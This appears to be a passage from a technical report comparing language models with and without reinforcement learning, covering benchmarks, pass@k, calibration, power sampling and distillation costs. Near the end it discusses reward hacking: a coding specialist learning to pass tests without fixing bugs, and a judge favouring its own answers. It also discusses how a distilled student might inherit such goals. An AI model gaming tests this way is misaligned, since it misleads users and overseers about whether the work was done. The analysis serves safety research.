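A model without RL loses very little on recalling facts, a good deal on hard exam questions, and probably most of its ability in competition maths and long tasks with tools. In early 2025, models without reasoning training were about five or six months behind the frontier on a general index of capability, and the gap has probably grown to more than a year since. Forecasting may be an exception, since a model without reasoning training led one well-known forecasting test in late 2025, and base models are often better calibrated than the finished models that developers build from them.

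### The same model before and after

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing one model's scores at the end of pretraining and at release. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores from both stages, but the only tests used at both are MMLU-Pro (academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions). DeepSeek also tested V4-Pro's base model on MATH and HumanEval (short programming problems), but used harder maths and programming tests for the finished model, presumably because finished models now get nearly everything right on the old ones.

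| Test | Model | Base | Finished, quick mode | Finished, longest thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | V4-Pro | 73.5% | 82.9% | 87.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | V4-Flash | 68.3% | 83.0% | 86.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified | V4-Pro | 55.2% | 45.0% | 57.9% |
| SimpleQA Verified | V4-Flash | 30.1% | 23.1% | 34.1% |

Later training cut V4-Pro's error rate on MMLU-Pro by about half, from 26.5% to 12.5%. On SimpleQA Verified, V4-Pro scored less than three points above its base model even with the longest thinking, and ten points below it in quick mode.

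The base model of V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, trails V4-Pro's by 5 points on MMLU-Pro, but the two finished models score nearly the same. On SimpleQA Verified, Flash's base trails by 25 points, and the finished Flash still trails by 22 to 24. So later training seems to make up for a weaker base in reasoning but can't supply facts that the base never learned.

The test conditions differed, though. DeepSeek gave the base model five solved examples before each MMLU-Pro question and 25 before each SimpleQA question. It mentions no examples for the finished model, which had room for 8,000 tokens in quick mode and 384,000 in the longest mode. The 25 examples probably helped the base model by showing that every question gets a short answer, whereas a chat model may decline to guess. Some of the quick mode's ten-point drop could therefore come from the different test conditions. The finished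 model had also been through supervised fine-tuning and distillation, so the gains can't all be attributed to RL.

### One attempt or many

These scores count one attempt per question, a measure that researchers call pass@1. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

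RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 99.4%, because 256 attempts almost always include a correct one. If RL then raises the success rate on one problem to 80% and lowers it to zero on the other, average pass@1 rises to 40% and average pass@256 falls to 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared open base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters against versions trained by RL on maths problems with checkable answers. With one attempt per problem, the RL versions were well ahead, in one case by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model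 solved about 9% more than its RL version when both had 128 attempts. Programming and visual maths gave similar results, although most of the starting models in those tests had already had some instruction training.

A base model could do well on this measure by luck, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems from a grade-school math set, and for five of the six clear cases from AIME 2024, a hard school math competition. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model much more likely to use reasoning it already had available but adds no new reasoning. In their own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems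 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

The most direct reply comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that pass@256 falls but dispute that this shows RL teaches nothing. Developers typically let the model try each training problem about eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

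$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

If a model already solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, that problem counts as solved under pass@256. Further training on it can't raise the score, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which can make it fail other problems. In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter maths model, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 on two hard tests only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

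Chen and colleagues also found that a model trained with ordinary RL solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. This is limited evidence of a new ability, because the base model may already have been able to solve some of them occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

Other replies concern problems with many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL improves small steps the model can already do, and that these then combine into chains of reasoning the base model lacked. Suppose, for illustration, that a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. RL has only sharpened skills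 the model already had, but the model can now solve a problem that the base model almost never solved. The longer the task, the less it matters whether we call this sharpening old skills or creating a new one.

The design of the reward also affects what a model can learn. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work by Sun and colleagues showed models can learn problems they never solve at first, provided the reward gives credit for partial progress. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a middle position, in which RL sharpens the model's choices where the base model already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

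That seems about right, but it is only limited reassurance for someone planning to use a predictor, because pass@256 measures useful ability only when something can pick out the correct attempt. A test suite can do that for a program, but nobody can yet tell which of 256 forecasts of next year's inflation is correct. Yue and colleagues also studied small models with modest amounts of RL, mostly on school and competition maths. They left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually beat the base model at large $k$, and they suggested that what was missing might be long interaction with an environment, which is now a large part of frontier labs' training.

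### A controlled experiment with chess

This dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language models, because nobody knows exactly what was in their pretraining data and there is no agreed list of correct steps for a solution. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses chess instead, where the pretraining data and the correct steps are both known. Besides the findings on dividing a budget discussed earlier, the experiment shows what RL changes inside a model.

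The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. Each move takes four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They then fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces, which were trees of possible continuations written as moves, without words. Finally, they used RL to train models of four sizes, between 20 million and 680 million parameters, on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 if it made any mistake.

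RL improved pass@1 at every size, but pass@16 rose clearly only for the smallest of the four models. For the larger ones, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly, and extra pretraining was often a better way to raise it. These results agree with those of Yue and colleagues, but sharpening doesn't fully explain them. If RL only sharpened the model's move probabilities, raising each old probability to the same power and rescaling would give the new ones. This rule fit the results only moderately well.

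Because every position has a known best move, they could also track how RL changed the probability of correct and wrong moves. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move with less than a 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also strengthened wrong moves that were already likely, more often as the puzzles got harder. The gains and losses partly cancelled, which would explain why pass@16 hardly changed. RL also made the models explore more alternatives without looking further ahead, and they still did poorly on continuations longer than five moves.

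From these runs the researchers fitted a formula for performance after RL:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\bigl(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C_{\text{RL}}$ the RL compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The first term means that better predictors play better after RL. The second means that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to pass@1, and that this amount is larger for models pretrained on more tokens. Under this formula, the best RL share of compute is about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the compute budget where that size becomes the best choice.

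A predictor project with the same total budget would put that 20% to 28% into pretraining instead, increasing pretraining by 25% to 39%. In the chess experiment, this would be worse if the first attempt has to be right, but possibly better if the user can check sixteen attempts.

Applying the 28% to a frontier model would be a mistake. The formula covers total budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP, about a million times less than the largest runs of 2026. Puzzles have one correct move and a perfect checker, unlike most work people give to language models. The comparison also started from models already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, so it leaves out whatever that stage added. Finally, the 28% is a share of compute, and because RL typically runs at low utilisation, it could be close to half the cost.

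The researchers repeated part of the experiment in ordinary language, with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly about maths. As before, lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and more pretraining made RL work faster. They did not look for the best RL share there, or trace which solutions gained probability.

### Better reasoning or just longer reasoning?

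RL-trained models usually write much more before they answer, which helps by itself. Toby Ord tried to separate this effect from that of the training itself. He plotted the score of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. He then took the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model before reasoning training and measured how far it fell below that line at its own, much shorter output length. He counted that gap as the gain from RL at equal length and the rest of the improvement as the gain from writing more.

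| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the hardest MATH problems, the reasoning model generated up to 30 times as many tokens, and its users pay for them on every question.

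The longer reasoning was useful because RL had taught the model how to use it. A base model that continues for 30 times as long may drift off topic. Without some substitute for RL, a predictor that writes for longer still loses the gains in both columns. However, the split suggests that most of what is lost is a habit of working through problems, which a model might also learn by imitation.

Ord's figures also come from one company's first reasoning model, which had little RL by current standards. His starting point is an assumption, and it was a chat model that had already had some RL, so his split leaves out anything that earlier RL contributed. DeepSeek's modes offer a newer check on the effect of length because one finished model produces all of them.

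| Test | V4-Pro, quick mode | V4-Pro, longest thinking |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 (competition maths) | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7% | 37.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 56.8% | 93.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 73.6% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 59.1% | 67.9% |

The quick mode went through the same later training and still got fewer than a third of the HMMT problems right. DeepSeek trained it to be brief and its output limit is short, which exaggerates the contrast, but output length clearly matters a great deal in contests. It matters much less for the agent tasks in the last two rows, where even the quick mode can take up to 500 steps, run its code and read the error messages. The quick mode already has most of whatever later training contributes to agent work.

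### GPT-4.5 and the gap in months

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of a frontier model that relies on pretraining. It had far more pretraining than its predecessors and no reasoning training. It disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

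Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 on it and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scores 146.8, a lead of 9.6 points. The best models gained about 15.5 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025. At that rate, the frontier would have moved about 2 points in the seven weeks between the release of GPT-4.5 and that of o3. That leaves 7.6 points, or about six months of progress. The same calculation for two other OpenAI models gives similar answers.

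| Reasoning model | Released | Lead over GPT-4.5 | Lead after adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 5.1 points | 6 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 9.6 points | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 12.8 points | 5 months |

The estimate is less certain than the agreement makes it look. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4.5's score runs from 131 to 139, which alone puts the gap with o3 anywhere from four to ten months. Converting points into months also depends on the pace of progress, and RL is probably one reason for the recent pace. Before April 2024 the frontier gained only about 8 points a year, and at that rate 7.6 points would take eleven months.

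The table also understates the effect of skipping RL, because GPT-4.5 had more pretraining to compensate. A better comparison would hold pretraining fixed, which the index allows if SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all share GPT-4o's base model. The last version of GPT-4o scores 129.8, 17 points below o3 and 20 below GPT-5. On that assumption, the later training was worth 13 to 16 months of frontier progress. GPT-4.5's extra pretraining recovered about 7 of those points, at a much higher price.

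Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a pure predictor, because OpenAI trained both with RL from human feedback, in which the reward reflects which answers people prefer. That stage makes a model follow instructions and stick to the question, which raises scores on many benchmarks. A true base model would probably score lower on the index, though careful prompting would make up some of the difference.

The gap has very likely grown since. Epoch AI's two growth rates imply that reasoning models gain 8 points a year more than other models. If that continued from February 2025 to December 2026, a gap of 6 to 8 points would now be 20 to 22, or about a year and a half of progress. This is a long extrapolation from a short record. The gap should be smaller for a predictor whose mid-training data includes the output of RL-trained models, and it might be larger for one trained only on human text.

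### Where the loss falls

An average over many benchmarks hides the differences between tasks, which matter more to someone deciding whether a predictor would be useful.

Forgoing RL probably reduces performance most on long tasks that involve tools. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In the METR figures that Epoch AI republishes, that length is 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 39 for o1, 91 for o3 and 137 for GPT-5. If all four share a base model, later training increased the length fifteenfold. RL doesn't always produce such a gain. The length was 27 minutes for DeepSeek-R1 and 18 for V3, the model it was trained from, a difference well within the margin of error. R1's RL concentrated on maths and programming problems with checkable answers, which may explain why it improved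 performance on longer tasks so little.

The only base models in those METR figures are GPT-2 and one from the GPT-3 era, which managed tasks of a few seconds and are too old to indicate what current base models can do. A modern base model with good demonstrations would do far better. The base model in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* solved about 61% of SWE-bench Verified after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 80.6% for the finished V4-Pro. These are different models, so the 20-point gap only roughly indicates how much RL improves bug fixing.

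In competition maths, the loss depends almost entirely on which grade of predictor the project accepts. V4-Pro scored 31.7% on HMMT in its quick mode and 95.2% in its longest mode, and a base model trained only on human text would probably score below the quick mode. But K2-Horizon scored 92.5% on a similar contest before any RL of its own, which shows that a predictor can be excellent at competition maths if its developer lets it imitate models that had RL.

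Programming falls between these cases. V4-Pro's base solved 76.8% of HumanEval's short, self-contained problems, so pretraining alone clearly teaches a model to write a single function. The gap appears on larger jobs. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. Neither had reasoning training, so more pretraining doesn't reliably close the gap, and the quality of the data and of the earlier post-training must matter a lot.

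On factual recall, a predictor can beat finished models from leading labs. V4-Pro's base model scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, while DeepSeek measured 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 45.3% for GPT-5.4. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was far ahead at 75.6%. The models were again prompted differently, but these scores give no evidence that a model needs RL to recall facts.

### Forecasting

People often want a predictor for forecasting, and GPT-4.5 did well at it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* found that GPT-4.5 was the best model in its sample in October 2025, with a score of 0.101. Superforecasters,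 people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081.

One explanation is that forecasting from memory relies on broad knowledge, which comes from pretraining. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them only the question. Newer and more expensive models were not consistently more accurate. If years of additional RL had improved judgement about world events, the newer models should have been at least somewhat more accurate.

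*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared eight models with and without access to search. The benefit a model got from searching was strongly correlated with how many pages it read for each question (a rank correlation of 0.83) and only weakly with how accurate it was without tools (0.24). Without search, every model did worse than the market on 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, but with search, six of them came close to the market or slightly beat it. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible, and it puts a predictor at a disadvantage, because deciding what to search for, reading dozens of pages and knowing when to stop are agent work, where a model without RL is weakest. Ordinary software could do some of the searching and put the results in the prompt.

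### Calibration

A forecaster also has to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. The safety argument in *Using predictors in corrigible systems* depends mostly on calibration too, so a predictor without it would lose much of its purpose.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is the best study of calibration in base models. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of any single wording is a poor measure of its confidence. The researchers instead sampled many answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Base models were well calibrated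 when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned versions were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

They explain the good calibration as a by-product of prediction. If a base model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, it could reduce its loss by making its most likely answer a little less likely in those cases. Training should already have found such a simple adjustment. The argument works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer.

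That condition fails when the model reasons at length, because the model can't predict where a long argument will lead before working through it. As the theory predicts, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models also lost their calibration when they wrote out their reasoning first. This seriously limits the case for predictors. On a hard question, the user may have to choose between a quick answer with a reliable confidence estimate and a reasoned answer that is more often right but has a less reliable estimate.

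Much of the damage to calibration in finished models comes from what developers reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used in RL from human feedback give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model scores best by guessing. However, when finished models are asked to put their confidence into words, the confidence they state is better calibrated than their raw probabilities.

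RL with a different reward can improve calibration. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, a model that answers "yes" to a question with a 70% chance of "yes" earns 0.7 on average, no matter how sure it claims to be. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such rewards can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves. Now suppose training uses the Brier score as a penalty. If the true probability is $q$ and the model states $f$, the expected penalty is

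$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$$

which is smallest when $f = q$. With $q = 0.7$, a forecast of 70% costs 0.21 and a forecast of 99% costs 0.29, so honesty pays. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Several recent experiments show that this works. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), every model trained on such a reward had a better Brier score and lower calibration error than the starting model on 965 new questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on real outcomes, and the trained model beat larger models on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model, with search, on only about 2,100 questions. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5.

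A predictor-only policy would rule out all three of these models, so RL does have something to offer in forecasting. It is unclear how much a predictor would give up. The papers compare each trained model with the model it started from, which is sometimes called the base but had probably already been through post-training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repairing damage that post-training caused and that a pure predictor would not have. None of the three papers compares an RL-trained forecaster with a frontier-scale predictor given the same documents.

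The loss may also be small because a model may not need RL to forecast well. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that a model that reasons before answering did better than one that doesn't, but the difference disappeared once both had trained on proper scores. If the model gives its forecast immediately, one of those scores, the log score, is the pretraining loss applied to a single word. A developer could therefore train a predictor on thousands of resolved questions without RL, because only reasoning before the answer would need a reward.

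## How much of the loss can be recovered without reinforcement learning, and at what price?

A predictor could probably recover most of what it loses by skipping reinforcement learning (RL) if its developer trained it to copy models that did go through RL. The copying is cheap, but it may bring back the tendencies the project wanted to avoid. The other methods keep the model closer to a pure predictor but usually recover less. Using more computation per question can close most of the gap on easier maths but much less of it on hard competition problems, and it makes each answer ten or more times as expensive. Extra pretraining helps on all kinds of tasks but is very expensive.

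### Many attempts at one question

The simplest substitute for a better model is to let the same model try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 22 attempts include at least one success is

$$1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$$

Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so for a model with $N$ active parameters, $k$ answers of $T$ tokens each take

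$$C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2NTk$$

We can take realistic answer lengths from an experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 120 problems from AIME, the school maths competition, to a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and to a version they had trained with RL. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL version's 6,504. For a model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters, 22 answers of the shorter length take 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, while one answer of the longer length takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴. So 22 attempts take eleven times as much compute as asking an RL-trained model once.

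Using more tokens per question instead of RL can still save money for a project with few users. Skipping RL on a model the size of V4-Pro might save $5 million to $20 million. The extra 65,000 tokens per question cost about 23 cents at V4-Pro's launch price, so the saving would cover 22 million to 88 million questions.

Repeated attempts solve fewer real problems than the formula predicts. The base model got 10% of the AIME problems right per attempt, so 16 attempts should have solved 81% of them, but they solved only 30%. The 10% is an average over problems of very different difficulty, and the model had almost no chance of solving many of them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. A second attempt then adds nothing, although the formula gives 75%. The base model's 16 attempts still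 solved more than the 19.3% that the RL version solved in one attempt, but they used eight times as many tokens. With 16 attempts, the RL version solved 40%.

These figures also assume that something can recognise a correct answer. As *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out, only a few kinds of task come with a sound checker, such as formal proofs and numerical problems with an answer key. Even a software test suite can pass a faulty program. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. With unlimited attempts, the share of returned answers that are correct is

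$$\frac{p}{p + 0.05(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the chance that one attempt is right. This is 69% when $p$ is 10%, but only 17% when $p$ is 1%. A checker that works well enough on moderately hard tasks can therefore be nearly useless on very hard ones, which is where a predictor would need it most. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that false positives in software tests do limit accuracy in this way, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

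Without a checker, the system can take a vote and return the most common answer, which works if the model's most common answer is right. If 20% of attempts are right and 30% share the same mistake, extra votes only make the mistake more likely to win. In a favourable case, *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a vote among 16 attempts brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in maths, to 78.9% on MATH500, a sample of 500 competition problems. Its RL version scored 78.5% with one attempt. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, voting reached 67.0% and RL 74.0%.

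Repeated sampling doesn't change the model, so the model remains strictly a predictor. Picking the attempt that a checker scores highest is a mild form of optimisation, but picking from $k$ attempts can make any output at most $k$ times as likely, whereas RL has no such limit. If a harmful plan had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in one attempt, its chance of being chosen from 22 attempts would be at most one in 45 million.

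### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RL mostly makes a model favour answers that it already rates as likely, a different way of sampling might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with a method called power sampling. It aims to draw complete answers $x$ with probability proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for the whole answer. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. A more common setting, low temperature, sharpens each next-token choice separately and ignores what that choice leads to.

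A toy example from Ji and colleagues illustrates the difference. A model starts by planning 40% of the time and guessing the other 60%. Planning gives the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%, so ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. Low temperature makes the model guess even more often, because guessing is the more likely first step, so accuracy rises only to 74%. Power sampling compares complete answers, and the most likely one is a plan followed by the right result, so accuracy rises to 86%.

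There are too many possible answers to compute this distribution directly, so Karan and Du approximate it by revision. Their program has the model write a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the new version, depending mainly on how much probability the model assigns to it compared with the old one. It repeats this revision step ten times before adding the next block.

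| Method, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | None |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | None |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | 74.8% | About 9 times the tokens |
| Faster version (Ji and colleagues) | 75.8% | Under a tenth of power sampling's time |
| Vote among 16 attempts | 78.9% | About 16 times the tokens |
| RL version, one attempt | 78.5% | None |

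Power sampling recovers 87% of the gain from RL here, but low temperature already recovers 67% at no cost. The price of the remainder depends on the length of the answer. Each revision rewrites half of the existing text on average, so with $M$ revisions per block and blocks of $B$ tokens, the number of tokens grows by a factor of

$$\frac{MT}{4B} = \frac{10 \times 679}{4 \times 192} \approx 8.8$$

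for the 679-token answers in this test. With the same settings, a 6,500-token answer would need about 85 times the tokens.

Newer versions of the sampler need less computation. Ji and colleagues replaced the revisions with short look-ahead continuations from several candidate next steps, which cut the time per MATH500 question from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Their sampler also raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model, the largest they tried, from 39.2% to 79.3% on HumanEval's short programming problems. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) reduces computation by revising mainly at points where the model is uncertain.

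Other 2026 results make power sampling look less promising. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) compared one of the faster samplers with a much simpler procedure that generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and replaces the rest with copies of them. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% with the simple procedure and 70.6% with the sampler, so most of the benefit seems to come from picking probable text. When they trained the base model to match the sharpened distribution more faithfully, its answers became uselessly short, because a shorter text usually has a higher total probability.

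Power sampling also works badly with voting. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that using it before a vote lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three different arguments, each with probability 0.2, lead to the right answer, and one argument with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong one. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 60% to 30%. If power sampling raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, the wrong answer wins by 63% to 37%.

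The most discouraging result is on AIME, a harder benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. RL nearly doubled the score. Even on MATH500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base only from 71.1% to 73.5%, against 84.4% for RL, although the 71.1% baseline already used a fairly low temperature. Leading labs train with far more RL than any of these experiments used, so power sampling would probably recover a smaller share of the gap at the frontier.

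Power sampling would also distort the model's forecasts. If a base model gives an event a 70% chance and each outcome takes one word, sampling with $\alpha = 4$ turns this into 97%. The model's parameters don't change, but the system's answers are no longer calibrated. A careful user could switch power sampling off for forecasts and still use it for maths problems. Ji and colleagues warn that the method could strengthen a base model's hazardous tendencies as easily as its reasoning, and they recommend using it only on models that have had safety filtering or instruction tuning.

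### Imitating worked reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions can teach a model to check its steps and correct mistakes without being asked. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the model may have little to learn. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but whenever its most likely next token differed from the RL version's, the program used the RL version's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL.

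Even forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the RL version usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. The word probably cues a style of reasoning that the model had already seen in pretraining, so the trick might do nothing for a model trained only on human text. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the rest of the gain. The model has to learn from examples when to reconsider.

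In competition maths, K2-Horizon was about level with a finished model after learning by imitation, before any RL of its own. Software is harder to learn by imitation. On SWE-bench Verified, the base model tested still scored about 20 points below the finished V4-Pro after fine-tuning.

Training on model-generated solutions is very cheap. A million solutions of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $35,000 to generate at V4-Pro's launch price. Training V4-Pro on them once would take 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.03% of its pretraining compute, and add about $6,000. If people wrote the solutions instead, at an assumed $100 each, $10 million would buy only 100,000. The writers would also have to include the false starts that people normally leave out.

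How close the model stays to a pure predictor depends on who writes the solutions it trains on. Human solutions keep it a predictor in the looser sense that allows fine-tuning. Solutions from an RL-trained model teach it to predict that model, including its habits. The developer could also sample the predictor itself and keep only the attempts that reach the right answer. With a 10% success rate and 3,248 tokens per attempt, a million correct solutions would cost about $110,000. But the predictor would then be training on its own attempts, selected for success, which is close to RL.

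Imitation also makes the model more expensive to use, because its answers get longer. If they grew to the length of the RL version's answers, they would be about twice as long in Zhang and colleagues' test and up to 30 times as long in the Claude comparison that Toby Ord analysed. Longer reasoning also brings back the loss of calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found.

### Learning from RL-trained teachers

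Ordinary fine-tuning never lets a model practise recovering from its own mistakes, since all the text comes from someone else. DeepSeek avoided this with on-policy distillation, the method that took the place of a mixed RL stage in *DeepSeek-V4*. The model being trained, the student, writes its own answer. RL-trained specialists then supply their probabilities for each next token at every point in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward theirs by minimising

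$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student's distribution, $\pi_{E_i}$ is that of specialist $i$, $w_i$ is the specialist's weight, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the same measure of distance between distributions as before. Because the student wrote the text, it gets corrections for its own mistakes. It also gets them at every token instead of once per attempt.

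Distillation appears to preserve nearly everything that RL adds. V4-Pro, a distilled model, scores 95.2% on the HMMT maths competition and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek also reports that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes from using RL to train on many kinds of task at once.

Training the student is a small part of the cost. Writing each token takes the student about two operations per parameter, learning from it takes six, and scoring it with a teacher of the same size takes two. Assuming the student trains on 100 billion tokens of its own text, the total would be 4.9 × 10²² FLOP. That is 0.5% of V4-Pro's pretraining compute, or about $275,000 at 10% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

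Training the teachers is the expensive part, since each needs its own fine-tuning and RL. A predictor project would save money only by using teachers that someone else had trained. It would also need their weights, because DeepSeek's method compares probabilities across a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, and companies that sell access to closed models don't provide the full set of probabilities.

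The main safety argument for a predictor is that training penalises any prediction that departs from the evidence. Distillation weakens this argument because it penalises departures from the teacher's predictions instead. If RL has made the teacher 99% confident where the evidence supports 70%, the student reduces its loss by becoming 99% confident too.

The same could happen with goals. In the forum essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley (2025) argues that a student trained to copy a goal-directed teacher will learn a goal, or a mixture of goals, that produces the same behaviour. Dearnaley uses this as a reason to train on examples of well-behaved AI, but it applies equally to a badly behaved teacher. The essay also describes RL as a contest in which the learner exploits any flaw in the ratings. If RL had taught a coding specialist to pass tests without fixing the underlying bug,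 a student trained to copy it could pick up the habit without ever receiving a reward.

DeepSeek's specialists may be particularly exposed to this on tasks without checkable answers, where the same network wrote the answers and judged them against written criteria, and RL trained both abilities together. A specialist could learn to write answers that it favours as a judge, and then pass that on.

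Distillation has two advantages over direct RL. The student isn't rewarded for finding new ways to exploit the ratings, and the developer can choose the teachers. A project might accept a maths specialist but refuse a model trained to act as an agent. But Dearnaley's argument is theoretical, and only experiments can show how much of a teacher's motivation a student inherits. Until they do, a distilled model shouldn't count as a predictor.

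### More pretraining, or pretraining with labels

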